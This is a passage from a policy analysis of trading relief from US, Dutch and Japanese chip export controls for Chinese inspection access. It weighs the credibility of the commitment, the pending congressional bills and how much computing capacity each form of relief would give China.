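China also has no equivalent of Iran's treaty obligations. Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons, already accepted inspectors and faced Security Council resolutions that demanded action. The JCPOA expanded an inspection system with decades of experience, and basic inspections remained in place when the extra access ended. China has made no promise to limit AI chips, and no international agency has the right to count them. If a chip agreement failed, inspectors would probably lose all access.

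China would also be under less pressure to negotiate than Iran was. Many countries enforced sanctions on Iran's banks, shipping and main export. The chip controls affect an important industry, but China can still sell its goods abroad and is developing its own replacements for the restricted technology. A threat to bomb SMIC's fabs would also be far less credible than the threats Iran faced, because China has nuclear weapons.

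China's ability to retaliate could nevertheless make an agreement last longer. When the United States broke its promise in 2018, Iran spent a year asking Europeans for help they couldn't provide. If the United States stopped deliveries under a chip agreement, China could stop exporting rare earths the same week.

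## Whether Washington and its allies can keep a promise of relief

Before letting inspectors into a fab, China would want to know whether the relief would still be in place in three years. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how such doubts can ruin a bargain. He asked why states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was that a state won't believe a promise if the other side will later gain by breaking it and no higher authority can prevent that. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even between governments that are honest about their present intentions, because each has to guess what the other will want later.

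Fearon thought the problem was especially hard to solve when states bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, partly because the islands would have put him in a better position to demand more.

Chipmaking tools are a similar case. The more chips China can make for itself, the less reason it has to keep admitting inspectors, and it could close its fabs to them once its new scanners were running. After inspectors had read the logs in SMIC's fabs, American officials would know which parts SMIC couldn't replace, and SMIC couldn't undo that disclosure. Washington would then be tempted to tighten the controls on exactly those parts.

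In the earlier illustration, relief was worth 10 to China and admitting inspectors cost it 6. Suppose the relief arrives as 2 a year for five years, while China bears the whole cost at the start because inspectors learn most on their first visits. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that Washington cancels the rest, China can expect:

2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ≈ 6.7

That is barely more than 6. At 30 per cent it would expect about 5.5 and should refuse. The United States has the opposite worry if it delivers all the relief at once. It would give up 10 on the first day and get back 3 a year, so China would have to keep admitting inspectors for more than three years before Washington broke even.

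### The record since 2025

China would refuse the deal if the chance of cancellation were roughly one in four each year. US policy has changed often enough to make that risk plausible. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, then allowed them that summer in return for a share of the revenue. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* recounts that in December the administration cleared the much stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In January it added the volume cap and laboratory tests.

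The Commerce Department then approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. By May no chips had shipped to China under these approvals, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there. Beijing was partly responsible, because it held up the purchases. Still, a Chinese company that planned a data centre around the December announcement would have gained little.

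The November 2026 rule on remote access is probably more worrying for Beijing, because BIS dropped its earlier advice and applied the rule to chips already in use. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The only general exception covers systems that only recommend products or content.

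WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to do so. Congress didn't pass the bill, and BIS issued the rule anyway.

It is also unclear who could make a promise on Washington's behalf. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, thus also helped write the new restrictions.

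Even the text of a rule doesn't reliably show what the government will enforce. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have limited chip exports country by country. In May, BIS said it wouldn't enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months.

None of these reversals broke a written promise to Beijing about chips. Washington decided on the H20 and H200 sales unilaterally and could argue that it was free to reverse those decisions. The October 2025 truce is a better test, since both governments agreed to pause new export controls. The November rule tightened controls during the truce, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the rule as one of several strains on relations. American officials can reply that they had excluded national security controls from negotiation. An agreement on relief would have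 to define which controls it covered, or the two sides would soon have the same dispute.

### What Congress is adding

Until December 2024, BIS updated its chip controls about once a year. It then largely stopped, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out, and members of Congress began to write controls into law themselves. In November, they gained support because of a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping China get restricted chips.

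Three bills are now close to passing as part of the annual defence act. Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include them. Congress had not yet voted on the combined act, and its leaders had not published the final wording and could still remove the bills. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed at about this stage. But Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, that he expects Trump to sign almost anything in this one because he wants the military spending.

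The AI Overwatch Act would limit the president's freedom to allow chip sales. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a version Representative Brian Mast offered in June, would create two classes of chip. BIS would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips. These include any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and any data centre chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and has a TPP of at least 4,800. The second rule would prevent Nvidia from designing a new, weaker chip for China that avoids the ban. The H200, which is older and has a TPP of just under 16,000, would be in the less tightly controlled "covered" class.

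For a covered chip, BIS would have to send Congress the proposed licence 30 days before approving it. Officials would have to certify, among other things, that:

- the buyer would not help China's military or intelligence services, and that there were "verifiable and enforceable" ways to ensure this
- the sale would not reduce supplies for American buyers
- the sale would not harm America's lead over China in total installed computing power

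On-site inspection would be an obvious way to meet the requirement about the military. The requirement about computing power would be harder to meet if Washington offered many chips.

Congress could block a licence with a joint resolution, but the president could veto it. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Lau and colleagues' count, the Democrats will have at least 259 House votes and 56 Senate votes from January, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them within 30 days. A determined president could therefore allow sales of older chips despite opposition in Congress.

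Mast's version would also cancel every existing licence for covered chips, including the H200 approvals, and freeze new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It sets no deadline for the strategy. Chinese negotiators could cite the cancellations as proof that Congress can revoke relief the administration has already granted.

The new section of law has no presidential waiver. It is less clear how long the ban on the best chips would last. Eastland reports "at least 18 months", while Lau and colleagues describe the updated bill as a permanent ban. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but BIS can revise the thresholds after 18 months. The June version of the bill would let BIS revise them 24 months after the strategy reached Congress.

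**The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of exported advanced chips. Representative Bill Huizenga's version, another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with a study of which mechanisms would work. The act would not stop a president from offering relief, and it might make the chips easier to count after delivery. But Chinese security officials already distrust American chips, and a tracking mechanism required by the US government would give them another reason to do so.

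**The MATCH Act** deals with chipmaking tools and the allies that supply them. The version that went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days, US agencies would review which tools count as "key chokepoint" equipment and which Chinese fabs make advanced chips. They would consider whether China or another adversary already makes a comparable tool in large numbers.
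2. Meanwhile, American diplomats would ask allied suppliers to adopt matching controls.
3. After 240 days, the agencies would have to certify that the allies had done so, or name those that hadn't.
4. The Commerce Department would then extend US controls to the tools those allies export and require a licence to service equipment in the listed fabs.

As introduced, the bill gave allies only 150 days and named five Chinese firms in its text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Eastland says the version cleared in December no longer bans servicing at restricted fabs outright, but would require companies such as ASML to get American permission.

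The April text has a waiver, but it would not help a president who wanted to make a deal with China. The president could use it only once, to give allies another 60 days, and only if they were already taking steps to tighten their controls. If the act became law at the end of 2026, the allies would have until late August 2027, or late October with the waiver, and the act would expire after five years, at the end of 2031.

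Assuming that the final wording resembles these versions, a president could still offer the following:

| Relief | What he could do |
|---|---|
| Servicing of DUV machines | License it |
| H200s and other older chips | License them after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| HBM | Probably the same, since HBM has the same control number as AI chips but isn't "restricted" |
| B200s and newer chips | Nothing for at least 18 months |
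| DUV and EUV tools | Make exceptions to a presumption of denial, if the Dutch agree |

The offer on chips would lose value quickly, because for about two years the president could not allow sales of any chip better than the H200, which Nvidia has already surpassed. His offer on servicing would be worth more than it is today. If ASML engineers needed American permission for each visit to SMIC, Washington could grant it in return for inspections.

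The Business Times argues that the three bills would turn the controls into law that a future president couldn't "trade away over dinner". That is mostly true of the best chips, but elsewhere the president would keep a good deal of discretion. This discretion would help in making an offer but do little to persuade Beijing that the offer will last.

### The legal form of a promise

Washington could put relief into several legal forms, which differ in how hard they are to create and how hard they are to undo.

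| Form | What it takes to grant relief | What it takes to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A decision by BIS | A decision by BIS |
| Rule | Publication by BIS | Another rule |
| Executive agreement | The president's signature | The president's decision to leave |
| Statute | A vote of both houses and the president's signature, or a veto override | The same again |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Usually, notice from the president |

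A licence gives the least protection because BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice. BIS can replace a rule almost as fast, although rules seem more solid because they apply to everyone. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement that an agency consult the public before it acts. BIS put the November rule into effect the day it published it, and will take comments for two months afterwards. The same exemption blocks most court challenges, so Nvidia would have little chance of getting a judge to restore its relief.

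The president can offer an executive agreement without a vote in Congress. Beijing would get a signed text and could complain publicly about a breach. But the next president could withdraw from it, as Trump withdrew from the Iran deal, and an executive agreement can't override a law like the Overwatch ban.

A chip treaty would need the votes of 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it, but a president could probably end it alone. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump took it out of the INF Treaty in 2019, each on six months' notice and without a vote in Congress. Ratification would at least show Beijing that both parties accepted the deal, which may be worth more than the treaty's legal status.

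A statute is the hardest to undo, because a president who disliked it would need Congress to repeal it. But to bind a president, it would have to require BIS to approve specified sales for as long as China gave inspectors the agreed access. A law that merely allowed BIS to approve licences would leave the decision to each administration. The statute would also have to stop other agencies from blocking the same sales, for example by sanctioning the buyer.

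Under the MATCH Act, if an ally adopts matching controls, US agencies *may* lift the American controls on its exports. If the agencies find that the ally has since weakened its controls, they *must* reimpose the American ones within 60 days. Congress could write a similar clause for China, with inspection access in place of matching controls. Beijing would want the clause to require Washington to grant relief when China complied, not only to withdraw it when China didn't.

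Someone would still have to decide whether China was complying. If the president decides, he can end the relief whenever he likes by declaring a violation. The promise is more believable if the decision rests on the inspectors' reports, but Congress would then be giving a foreign or international body a say over American exports, which the members who wrote the Overwatch Act wouldn't readily accept. The new Congress seems very unlikely to pass any law that guarantees China chips, so the most likely form of promise is an executive agreement carried out through licences, which is among the weakest. Negotiators would have to make up for this weakness, for example by delivering relief in instalments.

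### Why the allies have to agree

Washington can't deliver relief on chipmaking tools by itself. ASML needs a Dutch licence to ship a scanner, and Japan controls the exports of Tokyo Electron, which makes most of the world's coating and developing machines. A fab needs these machines as well as scanners, because they apply the light-sensitive layer to a wafer before it enters the scanner and develop the pattern afterwards.

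Dutch promises have been unreliable too. At the start of 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked an export licence for some of the company's better DUV machines, affecting a few customers in China.

With three governments involved, China would have to trust all of them. Suppose each has an 85 per cent chance of keeping its word, and they decide independently:

0.85³ ≈ 0.61

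Relief worth 10 would then be worth about 6.1 to China, against a loss of 6 from admitting inspectors. The three would not decide independently, though. If Washington broke its promise, it would press the others to follow, and it could use its extraterritorial rules against them if they didn't. European governments faced this kind of pressure when they tried to keep trading with Iran. China therefore gets little protection from a Dutch promise if Washington changes its mind, but it could still lose the benefit of American relief if the Dutch change theirs.

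If The Hague refused to take part, Washington could still release American etchers and deposition machines, which would be useful to China because it already owns hundreds of DUV scanners. Nikon of Japan also makes DUV scanners, so Tokyo could supply some in place of the Dutch, but only ASML makes EUV scanners. If Japan refused, China could buy more scanners but might struggle to get the coating machines they need. In either case China would receive less and would presumably offer less access.

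An ally might also loosen its controls before China admits any inspectors. The Dutch government has a commercial reason to do so, because ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China. Beijing would have good reason to encourage this, since it could then buy scanners without granting access in return. Washington can now choose whether to respond, but the MATCH Act would require it to impose its own controls once US agencies found that the Dutch had weakened theirs.

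The act could also make relief harder to deliver. If Washington agreed a deal with China and asked the Dutch to license scanners for SMIC, the agencies would have to be satisfied that Dutch policy was still presumptive denial, or reimpose American controls on the sales the president had just promised. A few licences for named machines might pass as exceptions, but a general reopening of DUV sales almost certainly would not, so the president would have to go back to Congress or wait for the act to expire.

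The three governments would do best to agree, before talking to Beijing, on which machines to offer and what access to seek for each. That would be difficult at the moment because the MATCH Act would have American diplomats spend most of 2027 asking the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls, under threat of American controls if they refuse. The diplomats could hardly ask both governments to plan for loosening those controls at the same time.

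## What capability relief would hand over, and whether it can be taken back

If China closed its fabs to inspectors, Washington could stop granting relief, but it couldn't always recover what it had already granted. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia loses access to them when its contract ends, but a fab that has bought a scanner can keep making chips with it for years.

A common unit makes such different things easier to compare. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, uses the H100-equivalent, the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100. It expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Peak figures ignore memory and software, so they probably overstate how well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is much less mature.

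### Rented chips

Remote access would add computing power faster than any other form of relief, because many of the chips are already running. The November 2026 rule gives some idea of the scale. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, or $430 billion a year at that rate, so the forecast loss would be 10 to 14 per cent. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.4 to 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

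This is only a rough guide to what Chinese companies might rent. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so part of the lost revenue would come from customers with no link to China. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects no effect on total sales because other customers are waiting for the chips. If she is right, reopening remote access would leave fewer chips for those customers.

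Remote access is also the easiest relief to withdraw. A provider can close an account in minutes, and BIS can refuse new chips to providers that don't cooperate. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Those disclosures would help outsiders notice a provider that kept serving Chinese customers. But a Chinese lab would keep any model it had already trained, because it could download the weights. Better models might overtake that model within months, but it would still be just as useful to someone who wanted help with a weapon.

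### Chips approved and chips delivered

In November 2026 Representative Brian Mast used his powers as a committee chairman to publish licensing figures that BIS normally keeps confidential. The figures, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

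BIS gave Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD everything they asked for, but it approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips that Alibaba wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). The approvals included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X. The committee's document doesn't specify which model each company sought, according to Business Today, but Vishal Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives the supplier for several of the largest approvals. Counting subsidiaries, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD. Didi, a ride-hailing company, could buy 24,780 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. With Alibaba's 75,000 from Nvidia, the four companies could buy about 250,000 Nvidia chips and 225,000 AMD chips.

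An H200 has the same peak computing power as an H100, and an MI325X has somewhat more, so the approvals came to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents or a little more.

Far fewer chips have arrived. In July a Commerce official told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Barkha Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October.

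CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in mainland China at the end of October, roughly three times its price a year earlier. At the earlier price, about $37,500 a chip, the $2.4 billion in revenue would equal some 64,000 chips, or about 7 per cent of the number BIS approved. This estimate fits CNA's report that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that the revenue may include Hopper products other than the H200, in which case the number of H200s would be lower.

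CNA also reports that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong because Beijing hasn't yet let them in. At $37,500 each they would be worth over $22 billion, many times what Nvidia has reported in sales, so Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them and could perhaps send them elsewhere. But if Beijing lifted its limit, the chips could be in mainland data centres within weeks. Washington should worry about them more than any other part of this relief, because revoking a licence wouldn't bring them back.

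### How much China makes for itself

McGuire wrote in May that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited a supporting estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The estimate put American production at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the American total.

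Epoch's estimate is higher. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's output. The top of Epoch's range is 6 per cent. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of China's AI chip output by computing power, which would put the country's total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 4.8 per cent of Nvidia's output. Including chips from other American designers, such as Google, would lower China's share.

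Much of the disagreement may come from memory. Epoch's 1.5 million chips include about 510,000 that depend on foreign HBM, which Huawei either stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in. Without them, Huawei would make 990,000 Ascend 950s, its newest chip, which has about half the computing power of an H100:

990,000 × 0.5 ≈ 495,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's output

McGuire's figure is therefore about right for what Huawei could make with Chinese memory. But 750,000 of those chips use slower memory, which suits the first stage of answering a prompt better than most other work. Huawei can make only about 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM this year, or half a per cent of Nvidia's output.

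American officials seem to have had a much higher figure in mind when they approved the H200. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about a report that officials had considered estimates of "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch now expects 430,000 of that older model, along with the 950s.

In six months, BIS therefore approved chips with about as much computing power as Huawei is likely to produce in the whole year. Nvidia will produce 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, by Epoch's figures. If all the approved chips reached China and it kept them in addition to Huawei's, the ratio would fall to 13. With all 3.4 million requested chips, it would fall to about five.

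The Institute for Progress reached a similar conclusion before the sales began. It estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The estimates depend partly on Chinese demand and on how many developers use 4-bit numbers, which newer Nvidia chips process much faster than the H200. The think tank also warns that Hopper chips such as the H200 compete with their successors for the same memory and manufacturing capacity. If supplies are short, each H200 made for China leaves less for American customers.

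A newer chip would make more difference. The Institute for Progress estimated that selling China the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, would reduce the American advantage from 31 times to less than four. Nvidia has asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration has not agreed.

### What is left when chip imports stop

Imported chips form a stock that ages. Suppose China imports 880,000 H100-equivalents every year, as many as BIS approved in those six months, and each chip works for four or five years before its owner retires it. Once imports have continued for at least that long, the stock stops growing because old chips retire as fast as new ones arrive. If imports then end, the stock shrinks as follows:

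| Years after the cutoff | Stock if chips last 4 years | Stock if chips last 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 million | 4.4 million |
| 1 | 2.6 million | 3.5 million |
| 2 | 1.8 million | 2.6 million |
| 3 | 0.9 million | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 million |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both service lives are assumptions. A company that couldn't buy replacements would probably run its old chips for longer, despite the electricity they use.

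The cutoff would take longer to work if relief had lasted only a short time. After two years of imports, China would have 1.8 million of these chips, none more than two years old. If the agreement collapsed then, China would lose none of them for another two or three years, well after the inspectors had gone.

How much that matters depends on what Washington wants the controls to achieve. Epoch expects Nvidia's annual output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents by 2028. China's 1.8 million imported chips would equal nearly 8 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output but less than 2 per cent of its output two years later. That shrinking share is somewhat reassuring if the main goal is to preserve the American lead. But if the trend in algorithms cited earlier continues, each chip could do as much in three years as 27 can today, so the same chips would become more of a problem for limiting dangerous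 training runs.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM relief would add computing power within months, because memory is what Huawei lacks most. The version of the Ascend 950 that Epoch expects Huawei to make with HBM this year has four stacks of 24 gigabytes each. If 80 per cent of chips survive packaging, which is what Epoch assumes for an earlier model, then a million imported stacks would produce:

1,000,000 ÷ 4 × 0.8 = 200,000 chips ≈ 100,000 H100-equivalents

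Epoch uses a deliberately low price of $15 a gigabyte for smuggled HBM, which would make the million stacks worth $360 million. That would buy fewer than 10,000 H200s at $37,500 each. Huawei would still have to pay for the rest of each chip it built with the memory, but the comparison shows why a seemingly small amount of memory can be a large concession.

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect. Huawei has been using up its share since, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would mean the cutoff took about two years to have its full effect. Most of the stockpile was an older type of HBM that doesn't fit Huawei's new chip, so the company had to keep making the 910C to use it.

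Huawei had stockpiled processors too. In 2024 it used a shell company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC, and many of the 910C's processor dies reportedly came from that foundry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that Huawei's own roadmap shows a 2026 chip less powerful than its predecessor. The likely reason, according to Epoch, is that Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, whose process ruins more large dies, so it shrank each die from about 665 square millimetres to 400. The supply from TSMC delayed the effect of the controls but didn't prevent it.

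Washington could prevent another stockpile by delivering only what a packaging plant needs for the next month. But finished chips would still last for years, and so would anything Chinese engineers learned by making them.

HBM relief will probably be worth less each year as China makes more of its own. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and Epoch's model projects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But even large amounts of foreign memory would not close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

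### What ten scanners could make

To see how much a chipmaking tool could add, suppose China bought ten top-end DUV scanners and used them only for the processor dies in Ascend 950s. The assumptions are:

- each scanner exposes 3,000 wafers a day on average, all year
- each wafer needs 50 passes through a scanner
- 140 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and 40 per cent of them work
- each chip uses two dies and has half the computing power of an H100

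The die size and performance come from Epoch. The yield is the insiders' estimate for SMIC cited earlier, and the scanner speed and number of passes are round numbers for illustration. A year's work would then look like this:

10 × 3,000 × 365 ≈ 11 million passes

11 million ÷ 50 ≈ 219,000 wafers

219,000 × 140 × 0.4 ÷ 2 ≈ 6.1 million chips ≈ 3.1 million H100-equivalents

The result is most uncertain because of the yield and the number of passes. The two are linked, because each extra pass is another chance to spoil the wafer. Varying both gives the following output, in millions of H100-equivalents a year:

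| Passes per wafer | 20% yield | 40% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 70 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Even the lowest figure exceeds what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Other estimates of processor output are similar to this figure, though it sounds implausible. The base case uses about 18,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that 20,000 a month could be enough for several million chips a year.

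Huawei is currently held back more by a shortage of memory than by a shortage of processor dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At a 40 per cent yield, Huawei's million or so Ascend 950s would need about 38,000 wafers, roughly a twentieth of the year's capacity. Ten more scanners would therefore add few AI chips until China had the memory to go with them. The 6.1 million chips in the example would need more than 24 million HBM stacks, nearly twice the number in the 2024 stockpile. China could instead ease the shortage by sending the scanners to its memory makers, which also use them.

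That could change by 2028, because Epoch expects China's HBM supply to grow so much that the performance of Huawei's processors becomes a bigger obstacle. A scanner that Washington releases in 2027 would be most useful just as that happens.

SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Delivery and installation would come before that, so a year and a half between the licence and the first chips seems reasonable. SMIC would have up to eight months of unfinished wafers on its production lines when relief ended.

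If Washington and The Hague then banned new scanners but still allowed servicing, the ten machines would keep making 3.1 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 15 million over five years. The chips that China had imported would nearly all have retired by then. Without servicing, output would decline. Suppose the scanners worked normally for a year and then lost half their output every year:

3.1 + 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 6 million

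That rate of decline is a guess, but at that rate the scanners would still produce more after the cutoff than the entire imported stock in the example.

### Servicing as leverage

By withholding servicing, the Dutch government could weaken the flow of chips from a scanner it couldn't repossess. ASML's maintenance matters especially for AI chips because they are large. As Epoch explains, the yield falls exponentially with the area of the die:

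yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

Epoch gives the example of a small smartphone die, of 137 square millimetres, with a yield of 70 per cent. The same process would have a yield of about 35 per cent for a 400-square-millimetre AI die, close to the insiders' estimate. If poor maintenance doubled the number of defects, both yields would be squared:

- smartphone die: 0.70² = 0.49, so the fab loses 30 per cent of its output
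- AI die: 0.35² ≈ 0.12, so the fab loses about 65 per cent

SMIC could make up for this by using some of its smartphone wafers for AI chips instead. While memory is scarce, SMIC has plenty of wafers to spare, so the threat to withhold servicing is weaker today than the formula suggests. The threat will become stronger when memory is plentiful and Huawei wants every wafer it can get.

Disabling scanners through software could in principle work much faster. Press reports in 2024 described a way for ASML to remotely disable TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. It is unclear whether the DUV scanners in China have anything similar, or whether it would work on a machine that a fab had disconnected from outside networks. The Chinese government would also be less interested in buying scanners if it thought the Dutch or US government could switch them off.

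Chinese fabs can protect themselves by stockpiling parts, training their own technicians and stripping some scanners to repair others, which is easier in a country with hundreds of scanners. They can also replace some foreign tools. American Affairs expects strong pressure on them to use more domestic equipment, partly because of the competition with the United States in AI. Progress varies by machine. Epoch notes that in March 2026 the Chinese company Naura unveiled a machine for bonding chips together, but doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Copying a scanner is much harder than keeping one running because it also requires suppliers for the lenses and light source.

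Servicing is therefore unusual because Washington and The Hague could grant it for a few months at a time. If China shut out the inspectors, engineers could stop servicing the machines, and by the estimate cited earlier, yields would begin to suffer in 12 to 18 months. The MATCH Act's licence requirement would make this easier to arrange. But the threat to withdraw servicing would weaken each time ASML replaced a worn part or a Chinese technician learned to do the work.

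### EUV machines

EUV scanners would let SMIC put more computing power on each wafer, as well as produce more wafers. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Matching TSMC could roughly double the computing power of each die. EUV would also replace some of the repeated DUV passes that lower the yield.

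If relief included EUV machines, SMIC would probably need years to learn to use them in mass production, which it has never done. During that time it would depend on ASML even more than it does for DUV machines, so cutting off ASML's support could do a lot of damage. After that, Chinese engineers would understand the process, and Chinese toolmakers would have a working machine to study. The MIRI draft's rule that members must approve every tool sale by consensus makes the most sense for EUV machines.

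Huawei is also trying to increase density by stacking processor dies. Many of the tools this requires aren't under export controls. If Huawei succeeds, EUV relief will be worth less. But each stack needs at least two good dies. Epoch calculates that at current defect rates, about 1 per cent of stacks made from very large dies would work, compared with about half of those made from smartphone dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in Ascend chips until 2030.

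### Ranking the forms of relief

| Relief | Rough effect on computing power | Time to first effect | What China keeps after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 2.4–3.3 million H100-equivalents a year | Days | Models it has trained |
| Servicing | Prevents a loss of output | Months | Repaired machines, which gradually deteriorate |
| H200s and similar chips | 0.9 million if China gets the approved number in a year, 3.4 million if it gets all it requested | Weeks | Chips that work for four or five years |
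| HBM | 0.1 million per million stacks | Months | Finished chips and any stockpile |
| Ten DUV scanners | About 3 million a year, if China has enough memory | A year and a half | Continuing production, which declines without servicing |
| EUV scanners | Up to twice the computing power per die | Several years | Machines and the knowledge of how to use them |

The table lists the forms of relief roughly from easiest to hardest to withdraw. A ranking by how much each would add to China's capability would depend on the date. In 2027, remote access and finished chips would help China most, followed by HBM. By the early 2030s, chipmaking tools would help most. A government that cares only about the next two years might therefore underestimate how much it would give up by conceding scanners.

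The easier relief is to take back, the less Beijing can generally rely on it. Beijing would probably grant more inspection access for a scanner than for rented chips, and Washington would be right to want more. China still seems to value remote access to chips, since it threatened countermeasures in response to the November rule. Remote access is therefore a sensible first offer, but it would probably not be enough to get inspectors into a fab.

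### Whether imports would slow China's own industry

All these figures assume that chips imported under relief would not reduce China's own chip production. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chips out of China could help Chinese chipmakers. If so, relief might leave China with less computing power in the long run, and a later cutoff would hurt it more.

Epoch describes one way this could happen. When AI developers push a chip to its limits, they find faults in its software, which the designer can then fix. Export controls send more of these developers to Huawei, which still needs their help. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. With plenty of H200s, DeepSeek and others would have less reason to try Ascend again.

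The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to the total instead of replacing Huawei's. It also expects Beijing to protect Huawei's sales with purchasing rules. Beijing's behaviour supports this. According to CNA, officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. A government that rations foreign chips this way can fill gaps in domestic supply without giving up much of the market.

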